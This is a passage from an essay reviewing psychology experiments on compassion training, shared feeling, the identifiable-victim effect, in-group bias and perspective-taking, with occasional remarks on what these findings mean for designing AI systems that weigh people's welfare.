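Zeng and colleagues report that practice time was unrelated to outcomes in the two-stage study, although one might expect women who practised more to change more if practice caused the changes. Of the 22 studies of loving-kindness, compassion and related meditations that they reviewed, only five found significant associations between practice time and more than half of the outcomes tested. These results are weak evidence against the training, because participants kept their own practice records, which may be inaccurate. But the changes could have other causes, such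 as the teacher, the group or the participants' expectations.

Expectations are a particular problem because the main outcome was how people said they felt. People who have spent a week learning to feel warmth can easily guess that the researchers hope they will report positive feelings, whereas people who have learned to memorise lists have no such clue. In the earlier experiment, the researchers also encouraged participants to use their training while watching the final videos, so the ratings show how people can respond when asked to be compassionate, not necessarily how they would respond in everyday life.

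The ratings may also not have measured distress and concern. "Negative feeling" covers empathic distress, but also sharing someone's pain and feeling sorry for them. "Positive feeling" is just as loose a measure of concern, since a person can feel pleasantly warm towards a crying woman without wanting to do anything for her. Batson told the two motives apart by giving people a chance to help or to leave, and people watching the videos could do neither. The study separates unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones, which is consistent with separating distress from concern but doesn't demonstrate it.

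The brain scans offer less independent support than they seem to, because participants who want to please a researcher can follow an instruction to feel warm, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex will change accordingly. Other studies also find more overlap between the empathy and compassion networks. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* summarises a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies that consistently linked compassion to the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, in or near the regions that empathy training had affected. The meta-analysis did not identify the orbitofrontal cortex as a common region, possibly because few of its studies used loving-kindness meditation. Compassion in general may therefore involve some of the same brain regions as sharing pain, even if a week of loving-kindness training mostly affects others.

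### Longer and better-controlled trials

The ReSource project, which Singer leads, is a much longer test. Participants trained for nine months in three equal modules. The Presence module trained attention and awareness of the body. The Affect module covered gratitude, loving-kindness, compassion and accepting difficult emotions. The Perspective module trained people to observe their own thinking and take other people's perspectives. Some participants took Affect before Perspective and others did the reverse, which helps separate the effects of these two modules from the effects of their order.

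Silveira, Godara and Singer (2023) summarise the results in *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*. The Affect module increased compassion for others more than the other two modules did, both on questionnaires and on a computer task called the EmpaToM. The Perspective module was the one that improved theory of mind, a form of cognitive empathy. Valk (2017) also reports structural changes in brain networks associated with social emotions and social understanding.

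This comparison is more informative than one with memory training because every module involved months of contemplative practice and promised some personal benefit. Expectations could still have affected the compassion results, since people who have spent three months practicing loving-kindness know they are supposed to feel it. The theory of mind result is less open to this objection because the task tests whether people answer questions about others' thoughts correctly, which they can't do just by hoping to do well.

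In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) reports no significant correlation between how strongly people empathise and how good they are at theory of mind. In the ReSource study, three months of practice at understanding others did not increase compassion as much as three months of practice at compassion, which suggests that understanding others does not automatically make people care about them.

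A smaller trial dealt with expectations more directly. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 57 adults to one of three four-week daily programmes. One group of 21 followed guided compassion meditations for about 20 minutes a day. Another 18 people used a salt-water nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, which the researchers described as a hormone that increases compassion. The last 18 did neither. All three groups also listened each day to a short true story about someone suffering, such as an orphan or a homeless veteran.

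The nasal spray was meant to make its users expect to become more compassionate, just as the meditators did. The group that only listened to stories controlled for familiarity, because people may come to care more about someone by hearing about them repeatedly. Before and after the four weeks, participants heard 24 such stories in a scanner. The researchers asked the meditators not to meditate during the final scan, so the results reflect an unprompted response more closely than those of the earlier video experiment did.

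The meditators' medial orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the stories than that of the group that only listened. This region was one of those that had changed after compassion training in Zurich. The difference held after the researchers corrected for testing many places in the brain, some of which will show a difference by chance. The meditators differed from the placebo group in a similar way, but only without that correction. Ashar and colleagues conclude that placebo effects explain part of the change.

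Meditators with larger increases in this brain activity also tended to have larger increases in a compassion score (*r* = 0.50, *p* = 0.04). The sample was small, so the true correlation could be far weaker. The score combined tenderness, distress, and judgements such as how similar the sufferer seemed and whether they were to blame for their situation. This makes it a poor test of whether concern can rise without distress. The meditation also took about ten times as long each day as the spray or the stories, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of compassion from those of time and effort.

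Ashar and colleagues note that other trials have had mixed results. The ReSource project found specific effects of compassion training, but several studies found little or no difference between compassion meditation and an active control, a comparison group that also does something demanding.

In the app trial, Silveira and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed data from 218 of them. Of these, 70 did a ten-week partner exercise. Each day, one partner described a difficult situation and then something they were grateful for, while the other listened silently and without judging. Then they swapped roles. Another 77 did mindfulness exercises alone, such as paying attention to their breathing, and 71 waited before doing the partner exercise. The table gives the regression coefficient β, the estimated change over the training, for each group.

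| Measure | Partner exercise | Partner exercise after waiting | Mindfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported compassion for others | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported compassion for oneself | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Compassion on the EmpaToM task | 0.08 (*p* = 0.08) | 0.11 (*p* = 0.06) | Not significant |

The first three rows are statistically significant, but the last is not. People said they had become more compassionate, but their compassion in response to particular videos barely changed. Theory of mind did not change either, as the researchers had predicted, because neither exercise trained it.

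Silveira and colleagues had also predicted that the partner exercise would increase compassion more than mindfulness would. The self-report estimates do not support this, since the estimate for mindfulness falls between those for the two partner groups. This may be because the partner exercise, unlike loving-kindness meditation, does not ask people to practise compassion explicitly, or because anyone who completes ten weeks of self-improvement is likely to report some improvement.

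In the trial's mindfulness group, a fall in empathic distress partly accounted for the rise in self-compassion (indirect effect 0.07, 95% CI 0.02 to 0.14). Learning to pay attention to one's breathing may therefore reduce distress without being taught to care for others. But the indirect effect was small, and it concerned compassion for oneself rather than for a person in need.

### Does training make people help strangers?

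To see whether compassion training changes behaviour as well as ratings of compassion, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer built a computer game that measures helping. Two players move through a maze, each towards their own treasure, which is worth real money. Gates block their paths, and keys of the right colour are scarce, so a player often needs one from the other. Klimecki and Singer report that people helped more after several days of compassion training, while people who had trained their memory did not. Those who had practised compassion more also helped more when the other player could not return the favour. The people they helped were strangers, and the game had no obvious connection with the training.

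In another study that Klimecki and Singer describe, Weng and colleagues had people watch one player in a money game treat the other unfairly. After two weeks of compassion training, participants spent more of their own money to restore the balance between the two players.

Condon and colleagues tested helping outside a game by having a person on crutches enter a room where all the seats were taken. People trained in compassion gave up their seats more often than untrained people. But people trained in mindfulness did too, which suggests that general effects of meditation, such as noticing one's surroundings more, may be enough to increase helping.

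The trial with the nasal spray measured compassion by donations to charity, as Ashar (2016) reports in an earlier paper on the same research. Participants could donate up to $100 of their own earnings to a charity helping each person they had heard about, and meditation increased donations relative to the comparison groups. The researchers had excluded people who said beforehand that they would not donate, which favoured this result. The trial therefore shows that training can increase giving among people already willing to give.

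None of these experiments tests whether training leads people to help members of other groups as much as their own. The strangers in the maze game had no group identity that set them apart from the participants. The charity stories featured equal numbers of Black and White people, but the main results are averages over all the stories. Average donations could rise while the gap between groups stayed the same or grew. For example, a donor who gives $20 to people like herself and $10 to others before training might give $30 and $15 afterwards. She would be 50% more generous to both groups, but the gap would have grown from $10 to $15.

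### What carries over to the design of AI systems

Batson's method may be the most useful for designers because it does not rely on self-reported feelings. A developer could give a system an easy way to stop receiving evidence of a user's suffering, such as changing the subject or ending the conversation, and measure how often the system uses it. If the system helps frightened users only when it has no way out, it is behaving like the distressed participants, regardless of how its replies sound. The developer would also have to check whether leaving was good for the user, since a system that refers someone to a doctor may be doing the right thing.

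The training studies suggest that designers do not need to copy distress to get something like concern. In people, warmth towards someone who is suffering can increase without more negative feeling, and training in understanding others does not increase compassion as much as training in compassion does. If machines are similar, better estimates of what users feel will not by themselves make a system give more weight to users' welfare, and designers will have to work on that separately.

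The resulting concern would not necessarily be impartial, though. Loving-kindness training starts with someone the participant already loves and tries to extend that feeling to strangers, which would hardly be necessary if concern were impartial. Batson and colleagues produced concern for Elaine by making her seem similar to the participant, and in a later experiment, concern for one sick child led people to move her up a waiting list ahead of children in greater need. A system that closely imitated human concern could therefore reproduce proximity bias even if it had no distress.

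We can also learn little from the experiments about a system that has no feelings. All the participants could feel pain and affection, and the training used both. In Zurich they learned compassion by picturing a person they loved, such as a child, and noticing the warmth this produced. Training in compassion alone did not remove their negative feelings. People who can feel distress can therefore feel concern without becoming more distressed, but we don't know whether a system that has never felt anything could have anything that deserves to be called concern.

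## Do the proximity and identifiable-victim biases come from shared feeling?

If shared feeling causes proximity bias and the identifiable-victim effect, a system that understands people without sharing their feelings might treat them more fairly than people treat each other. The psychologist Paul Bloom has made the best-known argument that shared feeling causes these biases, but later experiments have weakened some of the findings he relied on.

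### Bloom's case against shared feeling

Bloom summarised his book on empathy in a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, *Against Empathy*. By "empathy" he means affective empathy. He doesn't object to cognitive empathy, which he considers morally neutral.

Paul Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight. He accepts that people are kinder to whoever is in the light, but says it falls on few people at a time and often on the wrong ones. He argues that empathy is biased because people feel more for those who are attractive or belong to their own race. He also calls it "innumerate", because people don't feel empathy for statistics. If a vaccine saves many children but makes one girl fatally ill, people can feel for her and her family, but not for the children who would have died without the vaccine, since nobody knows who they are. The programme will therefore probably close.

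He also points to news coverage. When Natalee Holloway, a young white American, disappeared in Aruba in 2005, the networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the mass killing in Darfur, according to a count Bloom takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. But Holloway was a single, named person from the viewers' own country, and her disappearance was a mystery. Any of these differences could explain the coverage, whether or not shared feeling played a part.

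Bloom's experimental evidence includes Batson's waiting-list study. Most participants left the sick child, Sheri Summers, in her place on the list, but those who first imagined how she felt were more willing to move her ahead of children in greater need. Bloom attributes this to feeling her pain, but Batson uses "empathy" to mean concern. This is a problem for Bloom because he recommends concern as the alternative to feeling others' pain.

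Bloom calls his alternative rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without feeling their pain, and using reason to decide whom to help. He agrees with Hume that reason needs some motive to act on, and in *Empathy and Its Discontents* (Bloom, 2017) he calls compassion "a better prod to moral action" than empathy. In Boston Review, he rejects the view that the two are inseparable. But if compassion also favours Sheri Summers, all the fairness has to come from reason. And if reason can correct compassion, perhaps it can correct empathy as well.

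### Do people choose whom to feel for?

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) make this reply in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. They concede that spontaneous empathy favours people who are close and that it responds poorly to large numbers of people. But they argue that empathy involves imagining what others feel, and people can decide what to imagine. Someone who notices that she is thinking only about the child in the photograph can make herself think about the others. They claim that this corrects the bias only partly.

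The psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham go further. In their response to Bloom, they argue that empathy's limits come from the choices people make as they balance competing goals (summarised in *Does empathy have limits*, on Inzlicht's website). Cameron and his colleagues had already written in an editorial, quoted by the University of Iowa (2015), that the limits can change "depending on what we want to feel". Zaki likewise argues in *Empathy Is a Moral Force* that the limits often reflect people's motives and that motivating people to empathise can overcome them. On this view, a person may feel little about a famine because she suspects that feeling more would cost her money or exhaust her.

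There is some evidence that people avoid empathy. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues developed a task in which people repeatedly choose whether to empathise. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, they report that people avoid empathy because of the mental effort.

Mood may also affect how much people favour an identified victim. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) had 197 students watch sad, neutral or cheerful videos, then read about either one identified sick child or sick children in general, and invited them to donate to a charity for sick children. After sad videos, students gave an average of 5.06 shekels for the identified child and 2.86 for children in general. After neutral videos, the averages were 4.72 and 2.70. After cheerful videos, the identified child received less, 4.44 against 5.64, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sabato and Kogut suggest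 that happy people keep their distance from a sad story to protect their mood. This fits Cameron's view, but the evidence is weak. Each of the six groups had only about 33 students, and the test of whether mood changed the effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08) until the researchers combined the sad and neutral groups.

Even if people often avoid feeling, that doesn't mean they could feel a million times as much for a million people as for one if they wanted to. Cameron's view is also compatible with a modest version of Bloom's. If a donor chooses to feel for her compatriots and gives them more as a result, shared feeling is still part of the cause. But where the bias starts matters to a designer, because if it starts with what people want, a system that learned the same preferences would have the same bias without feeling anything.

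### One child or many

Shared feeling can cause the identifiable-victim effect only if identifying a victim makes people share more feeling and this extra feeling makes them give more. The most cited experiments, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, appear to support both steps. They compared an appeal for one identified child with one that gave statistics about millions of people in need. According to *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018), participants reported stronger emotions about the single child and were willing to donate more.

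Small, Loewenstein and Slovic also prompted some participants to think analytically before they donated. This lowered gifts to the identified child but did not raise gifts to the people in the statistics. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, describe a later experiment by Moche with the same result. If feelings only diverted donations from the people in the statistics to the child, analytical thinking should have raised gifts to them. These results support Bloom's claim that feelings produce extra gifts to the identified child, but they give little reason to hope that the money would otherwise go to the people in the statistics.

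Hart and colleagues point out that the original comparison also had several flaws. The appeal for the child had a photograph, told a story and explained how a donation would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points without a photograph or an explanation of how a donation would help, and it covered adults as well as children. People may simply prefer to give when they know what their money will do.

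Kogut and Ritov made a fairer comparison. They asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, and said that both cases needed the same total sum. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports that contributions to single children far exceeded contributions to the group, even though the group included some of the same children. Participants also reported more distress about a single child. Single children received more than the group only when participants were given the children's names, ages and photographs.

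Kogut and Ritov measured distress by asking participants how worried, upset and sad they felt. Like the ratings of negative feeling in the compassion-training studies, these answers don't distinguish shared feeling from sorrow or empathic distress. They show that single victims aroused stronger feelings, but not that participants shared any of the child's feelings.

### Compassion fade

Västfjäll and colleagues use the term "compassion fade" for the decline in feeling and giving as the number of people in need grows. To see how soon it starts, they asked Swedish students to donate to a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. When the donations were hypothetical, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the two together. When they gave real money from their own pay, the averages were 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for both.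 This smaller difference was significant on the researchers' one-sided test but would not have been on the usual two-sided test (*p* ≈ 0.10).

The feeling that declined was a positive feeling about donating, not shared suffering. Students who gave to one child reported feeling better about donating, and once the researchers controlled for this feeling, the number of children no longer made a significant difference to donations. In another experiment, the cheek muscle that people use to smile was more active when participants looked at one child than when they looked at two. Sharing a starving child's misery would be unlikely to make someone smile more. The students may have felt warmth towards the child or looked forward to the pleasure of giving. Västfjäll and colleagues treat compassion as a mostly positive, outward-looking feeling.

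In a further study, Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the decline in compassion by describing several children as a unit. This suggests that giving depends partly on how easily people can think of the recipients as a single unit.

### How large is the effect?

More recent work suggests that the identifiable-victim effect is small. In Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, it was about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.10) for a single victim and near zero for groups. At the single-victim effect size, a randomly chosen donor who read about an identified victim would give more than a randomly chosen donor who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

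Maier and colleagues repeated the work of Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in a preregistered study, meaning they set their plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance. They found no identifiable-victim effect.

In two experiments, Hart and colleagues also found no significant difference in donations between appeals for one person and appeals for many. They first showed 924 Americans an appeal from an invented charity for poor single mothers, which described one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the statistics about millions. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. The second experiment, with 1,085 people, removed the flaws in the original comparison, for example by combining each text with the same pictures.

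In their first study, Moche and colleagues asked people to imagine buying Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. Half of the participants also saw a photograph of one of the children. Those who saw the photograph offered slightly less than the others, though again the difference was not significant. A photograph alone may not be enough to make a victim identifiable, so the next study used a fuller description, with the same result.

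The table gives average donations from several of these studies, including a real-money experiment from *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016). The amounts are in different currencies, so they are comparable only within each row.

| Study | Comparison | Average donations | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Västfjäll and colleagues | One child or two | 37.7 or 26.3 kronor | No |
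| Västfjäll and colleagues | One child or two | 24.5 or 21.5 kronor | Yes |
| Sabato and Kogut, neutral mood | One identified child or sick children in general | 4.72 or 2.70 shekels | Yes |
| Dickert and colleagues | One identified child or one unidentified child | $2.76 or $3.26 | Yes |
| Moche and colleagues | Twenty children, with or without a photograph of one | $64.20 or $72.64 | No |

The negative results are compatible with the small effect that Lee and Feeley report. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, researchers need about 1,570 people in each of two groups. Moche and colleagues had about 490 in each group in their first study, which gives the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18, and Hart and colleagues' second experiment was only slightly more sensitive. But the results do count against an effect large enough to explain why people follow the story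 of one missing teenager and ignore a massacre.

### Changing feelings without changing donations

If feelings caused the effect, an appeal that made people feel more should also make them give more. To test this, Moche and colleagues added a story to the child's photograph about Laura, a four-year-old who enjoys kindergarten because she can play with toys her parents can't afford. One sample of 596 people rated their feelings about versions of the appeal, and another sample of 1,209 said how much they would donate. Identifying Laura changed people's feelings but not the amounts offered. In a later study about childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents also changed people's feelings but drew smaller offers than a description of the hospital's work.

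Moche and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked some participants how much they would give to one child before asking how much they would give to all 20. In the first study, this raised the average offer for the whole group from $47.09 to $89.92. In the sample that rated its feelings, the question had no effect. A designer who wanted donors to respond to numbers would therefore have done better to change the question than to change how donors felt. All of these donations were hypothetical, though, and people may be more consistent with imaginary money.

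Feelings did affect giving in one way. People who rated their feelings before deciding on a donation offered more than people who rated them afterwards. But a feeling that raises donations produces a bias only if it raises donations to some recipients more than to others.

Dickert and colleagues tried to trace the steps from identification to donation. They asked 168 people in Germany about hypothetical donations to African children, some of whom had names and photographs. Participants formed a more coherent mental image of identified children, those with a more coherent image felt more sympathy, and those who felt more sympathy offered more. The strength of a chain like this is the product of its links, which here were 0.20, 0.17 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no relationship:

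0.20 × 0.17 × 0.29 ≈ 0.01

The chain was statistically significant but very weak, and it disappeared when Dickert and colleagues repeated the study with real money. It also depended on sympathy *towards* the child, which is closer to concern than to shared feeling. The number of children seemed to matter for other reasons. In the real-money study, people who read about the much larger number of children at risk thought their donation would achieve less, and people who thought this expected less regret if they gave nothing. This might explain why statistics lowered gifts to the identified child in Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiments, since statistics can make a donation look small compared with the need.

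According to Moche and colleagues, the identifiable-victim effect and the preference for one person over several mostly occur when donors consider one option at a time. When donors can compare helping one person with helping eight, they typically prefer to help the eight. In the invented fund's choice between one named person and eight others, most people would probably agree with the software that gave everyone equal weight. If feeling for a single victim overwhelmed people's judgement, seeing a second option probably wouldn't change their minds.

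Shared feeling therefore seems to explain little of the identifiable-victim effect, which is itself only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sympathy, pleasure in giving, and doubts about whether a donation will help are better-supported causes. None of these experiments measured whether donors felt what the victim felt, so shared feeling could contribute nothing.

### One's own group and others

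The case for shared feeling is stronger for proximity bias. Bloom describes a European brain-imaging study in which male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. When they believed he supported their team, brain regions involved in their own pain responded. When they believed he supported a rival team, this response was weaker and regions linked to pleasure became more active.

Football fans have years of loyalty and grudges behind them. In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) tested whether a new group would have the same effect. They randomly assigned American participants to one of two invented teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers, but told them that the assignment depended on a personality test. The teams were competing for a prize of $1 per member. Participants then read about good and bad things that happened to members of both teams, such as sitting in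 gum on a park bench, and rated how good or bad they felt about each event. On a 100-point scale, their feelings matched the other person's fortunes 11.3 points more closely when that person was on their own team. The researchers call this difference "parochial empathy".

Participants in the experiment also preferred their own team before they read about anyone. Immediately after learning which team they were on, they reported liking, valuing and feeling connected to it over 30 points more than the other team. Feeling with particular people therefore can't have caused this initial preference.

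Some participants read a short description of each person before the event. Bryan, for example, was expecting his first child and working hard to impress his new boss when his computer crashed and he lost a week's work. These descriptions reduced the gap to 4.5 points. For minor events, the gap shrank mainly because participants felt less for their own team (57.7 points instead of 67.8). Their feeling for the other team also dropped slightly. Bruneau and colleagues found that descriptions made participants less likely to remember which team someone was on, which suggests they paid less attention to it. Descriptions of people's thoughts and feelings reduced the gap most, to 4.3 points, compared with 7.8 for physical descriptions.

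Personal detail made people's feelings less biased here, although it is supposed to give the identifiable victim an unfair advantage. The difference is that participants had the same kind of detail about everybody, while a donor who sees one name and one photograph has them only for the person in the appeal. A designer might therefore reduce both biases by giving a system equally detailed information about everyone it has to choose between.

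Participants in the team experiment rated their feelings but didn't help anyone. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied helping in three real settings, asking Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. People who felt more for the other group were more willing to help its members and less willing to let them come to harm. People who felt more for their own group were less willing to help the other group and more willing to let its members come to harm, for example by refusing aid that would help stop a terror attack (Pacific Standard, *The Many Sides of Empathy*). Both patterns remained after the researchers controlled for people's general concern for others.

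This is a correlation, and people may feel less for a group's members because they already dislike the group. But if feelings do affect helping, removing all of them would remove both the feeling for their own group that makes people less willing to help outsiders and the feeling for outsiders that makes them more willing. Outsiders would end up better off only if the first had the larger effect.

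Some people with strong feelings for others are unusually impartial. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their donations) and 176 members of the general public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on concern, and the effective altruists scored higher on several tests of reasoning. Both groups were more willing than the public to help distant strangers. Within the groups, people with higher empathy scores often had more impartial attitudes and gave more effectively, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning.

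Law and colleagues conclude that arguments against empathy may be misguided, but their empathy score combined concern, awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits, none of which is shared feeling. Bloom could accept the result as evidence for compassion guided by reason. The earlier brain-imaging research they cite is harder for him to explain. Organ donors' brain responses to their own pain and to other people's pain overlap more than usual, which suggests that they share feelings strongly and still make great sacrifices for strangers. This shows that sharing feelings need not make people partial, though it doesn't show that sharing feelings made the donors impartial.

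Shared feeling probably explains more of proximity bias than of the identifiable-victim effect. People share the feelings of their own group more strongly, even when the group formed only minutes earlier, and differences in whose feelings they share predict whom they are willing to help. But at least in the team experiment, people already preferred their own group, so shared feeling may strengthen that preference without creating it. To measure how much it adds, researchers would have to reduce shared feeling without reducing group loyalty, then see how much of the gap in helping remained.

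## Does taking someone's perspective without sharing their feelings avoid the biases?

If Bloom is right that shared feeling makes people unfair, someone who calmly imagines what others feel should treat them more fairly than someone who shares their feelings. Psychologists have run many experiments on perspective-taking, few of them to test this prediction, but the results bear on all three points where bias can enter a decision: whose case a person considers, how badly off she thinks each person is, and how much weight she gives each person's welfare.

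### The child on the waiting list

The best-known evidence on weighting is a waiting-list experiment that Bloom cites against empathy. It is one of two experiments that Batson (1995) reported in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a painful illness, whom the researchers had invented. Sheri was waiting for help from a foundation for terminally ill children. Participants could then move her ahead of children with a higher priority, who would have to wait longer.

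All participants heard the same interview, but each got one of two sets of instructions, which HotAir's *Why empathy is bad* (2016) reproduces. The researchers told half to stay objective and detached and not get caught up in how the child, Sheri, felt, and the other half to imagine how she felt and how the illness had affected her life. A third of the detached group wanted to move Sheri up, compared with three-quarters of the group that imagined her feelings.

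In this experiment, perspective-taking caused partiality, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will make people impartial. Sheri was a stranger to both groups, and one group favoured her more because the researchers had asked them to imagine her feelings.

In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Those who favoured a worker they felt for agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. Batson concludes that concern for a person and the wish to be just are independent motives, which sometimes lead to the same choice and sometimes conflict. The participants who favoured a worker could tell which choice was fair and still made the other one, although Bloom expects reason to keep compassion in check.

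### Imagining without feeling

Batson's instructions, though, told participants to "Try to feel the full impact of what this child has been through", so those who complied were at least trying to share Sheri's feelings. Batson attributes their favouritism to the concern they came to feel for her. We can't tell whether a detached understanding of her feelings would also have led people to favour her. Researchers would need a third group to test that, one that worked out what Sheri felt without dwelling on it, as a doctor might before writing a report.

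People may find it hard to take someone's perspective without feeling for them, even when the instruction sounds purely cognitive. In Batson's radio experiment, students who were asked only to imagine how the woman felt came to feel concern for her. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues note that empathic feelings often follow when people take the perspective of someone in need.

Telling people to be objective doesn't remove the bias completely either. A third of the participants given that instruction still moved Sheri up, perhaps because they had heard from her and not from the other children.

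It is also unclear which of the two instructions made the difference. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, by McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, describes "remain objective" as an instruction to inhibit perspective-taking. People may be mostly fair until asked to imagine Sheri's feelings, or they may imagine her feelings anyway and become fairer only when told to stop. Batson compared the two instructions with each other, so his percentages fit both possibilities.

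Imagining someone's feelings can also make people less selfish. In another of Batson's experiments, described in *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, participants chose whether they or another person would get the better of two tasks. Those who imagined the other person's feelings more often gave the better task away. Imagining themselves in the other person's place had no such effect.

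In both cases, imagining someone's feelings seems to have raised that person's welfare weight. Most people give themselves more weight than a stranger, so raising the stranger's weight brings the two weights closer together. But the children on the waiting list were all strangers to the participants, and raising Sheri's weight put her above the rest. So whether perspective-taking makes a decision fairer depends partly on whose interests are weighed against those of the person imagined.

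Perspective-taking may also change how people make tradeoffs between one person's interests. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, participants read about someone in an extremely painful, life-threatening accident and judged whether it would be better for that person to die or to be rescued, which would prolong both life and suffering. Taking the sufferer's perspective made participants give more priority to ending the suffering. Pain is easier to imagine vividly than years of later life, so a decision-maker who attends mainly to feelings may undervalue those years.

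### Does imagining make people more accurate?

Someone who gives everyone equal weight can still misjudge who needs help most. Most people expect perspective-taking to prevent such mistakes. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people online and asked who would do better, people who simply took the test or people who also took the other person's perspective. About 68% chose the perspective-takers and 16% chose the other group.

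The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell genuine smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict which activities their spouse would enjoy. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve their accuracy. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate overall and occasionally more confident.

The instruction made participants rely less on their own point of view, but whatever they relied on instead was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues point out that reducing a bias is different from increasing accuracy, citing an earlier study of married couples. Spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their partner agreed with them, because married people tend to like similar things. Similarly, a donor who stops assuming that a family abroad lives like her own still has to find out how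 that family lives.

Earlier research had given mixed results. In one experiment, people who took others' perspectives were better at picking out generous partners for a money game. But the partners were hypothetical, and the correct answers were the researchers' own judgements of them.

In the last of the 25 experiments, people who could talk to the other person became more accurate, while people who only imagined that person's perspective did not. Eyal and colleagues call talking to the person "getting" perspective rather than taking it. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of how people read minds, also recommends asking people directly, as the most widely effective method, and reports that people seem largely unable to tell whether a method is working while they use it. If the night nurse asked her patient what frightens him about the anaesthetic, she would learn in a few seconds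 that his brother once had a bad reaction to one. She could spend ten minutes imagining his fears without learning this, and still feel that she understood him.

### Misjudging outsiders

The fairness of a decision depends less on how accurate people are on average than on whether they make larger errors about some groups than others. Someone who underestimated everybody's suffering by the same percentage would still rank people correctly by how much they suffer.

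In a review of research on failures of empathy, Zaki and Cikara (2015) report that people sometimes fail to understand the emotions of those of another race. They describe a study by Cuddy, Rock and Norton in which participants saw photographs of Hurricane Katrina victims and attributed fewer secondary emotions, which are complex feelings such as anguish, to victims of another race. Participants who attributed fewer of these emotions to them were also less willing to volunteer for the relief effort.

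This is only a correlation, and people may deny that others feel anguish because they have already decided not to help. But it shows how someone could treat outsiders unfairly while sincerely believing that everyone counts equally. If she thinks that people of her own race feel fear and anguish, and that others feel only fear, she will help her own group first even if she gives equal weight to equal suffering.

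Zaki and Cikara recommend perspective-taking exercises for people who fail to understand outsiders, arguing that these exercises can improve accuracy. One of the two works they cite in support is a 2010 paper by Eyal and Epley. But according to Eyal and colleagues, telling participants in that research to adopt the observer's perspective did not significantly help them predict how attractive a member of the opposite sex would find them. The case for using perspective-taking to correct misjudgements of outsiders is therefore weaker than Zaki and Cikara suggest.

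Asking has better support, and even a partial improvement could be enough. In the earlier invented example, software underestimated a distant person's need of 66 by 15%, and so put that person behind a nearby one with a need of 60. If asking the distant person halved the error, the new estimate would put them first:

66 × 0.925 ≈ 61

### Whose perspective do people take?

Batson chose Sheri for his participants, but outside the laboratory people mostly decide for themselves whose perspective to take, and they can't take everyone's. Cameron and colleagues found that people avoid empathy because it takes effort. Imagining another person's thoughts also takes effort. Eyal and colleagues note that it requires time, motivation and attention, and that people who lack any of these fall back on their own point of view. People who shared nobody's feelings would therefore still have to choose whose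 perspective to take.

Even young children's decisions can depend on whose perspective they take. In *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children's developing preferences for equitable distributions*, children aged three to six chose how to distribute stickers between a recipient who had one and a recipient who had three. The researchers asked some children to answer for the poorer recipient and others for the richer one. Of those answering for the poorer recipient, 64% chose to leave both with the same number, compared with 46% of those answering for the richer one. Both groups had the same facts, so a decision-maker who considers only one side could reach a different answer without getting any facts wrong.

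People don't always choose to take the perspective of someone in their own group. *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, a study of racism in South Africa, recorded whether 85 White participants took the perspective of a White person and a Black person in each of two scenarios. One was about structural racism, which works through institutions, and the other was about an injustice between individuals.

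| Scenario | Took the White person's perspective | Took the Black person's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Structural racism | 70% | 38% |
| Injustice between individuals | 40% | 72% |

Participants also felt more concern for the White person in the first scenario and for the Black person in the second. Simple loyalty to one's own race would have produced the same preference in both. As the title suggests, participants may have been less likely to take a Black person's perspective when they did not recognise that anything wrong had happened. However, the study used only one scenario of each kind, so other differences between the two stories could explain the reversal.

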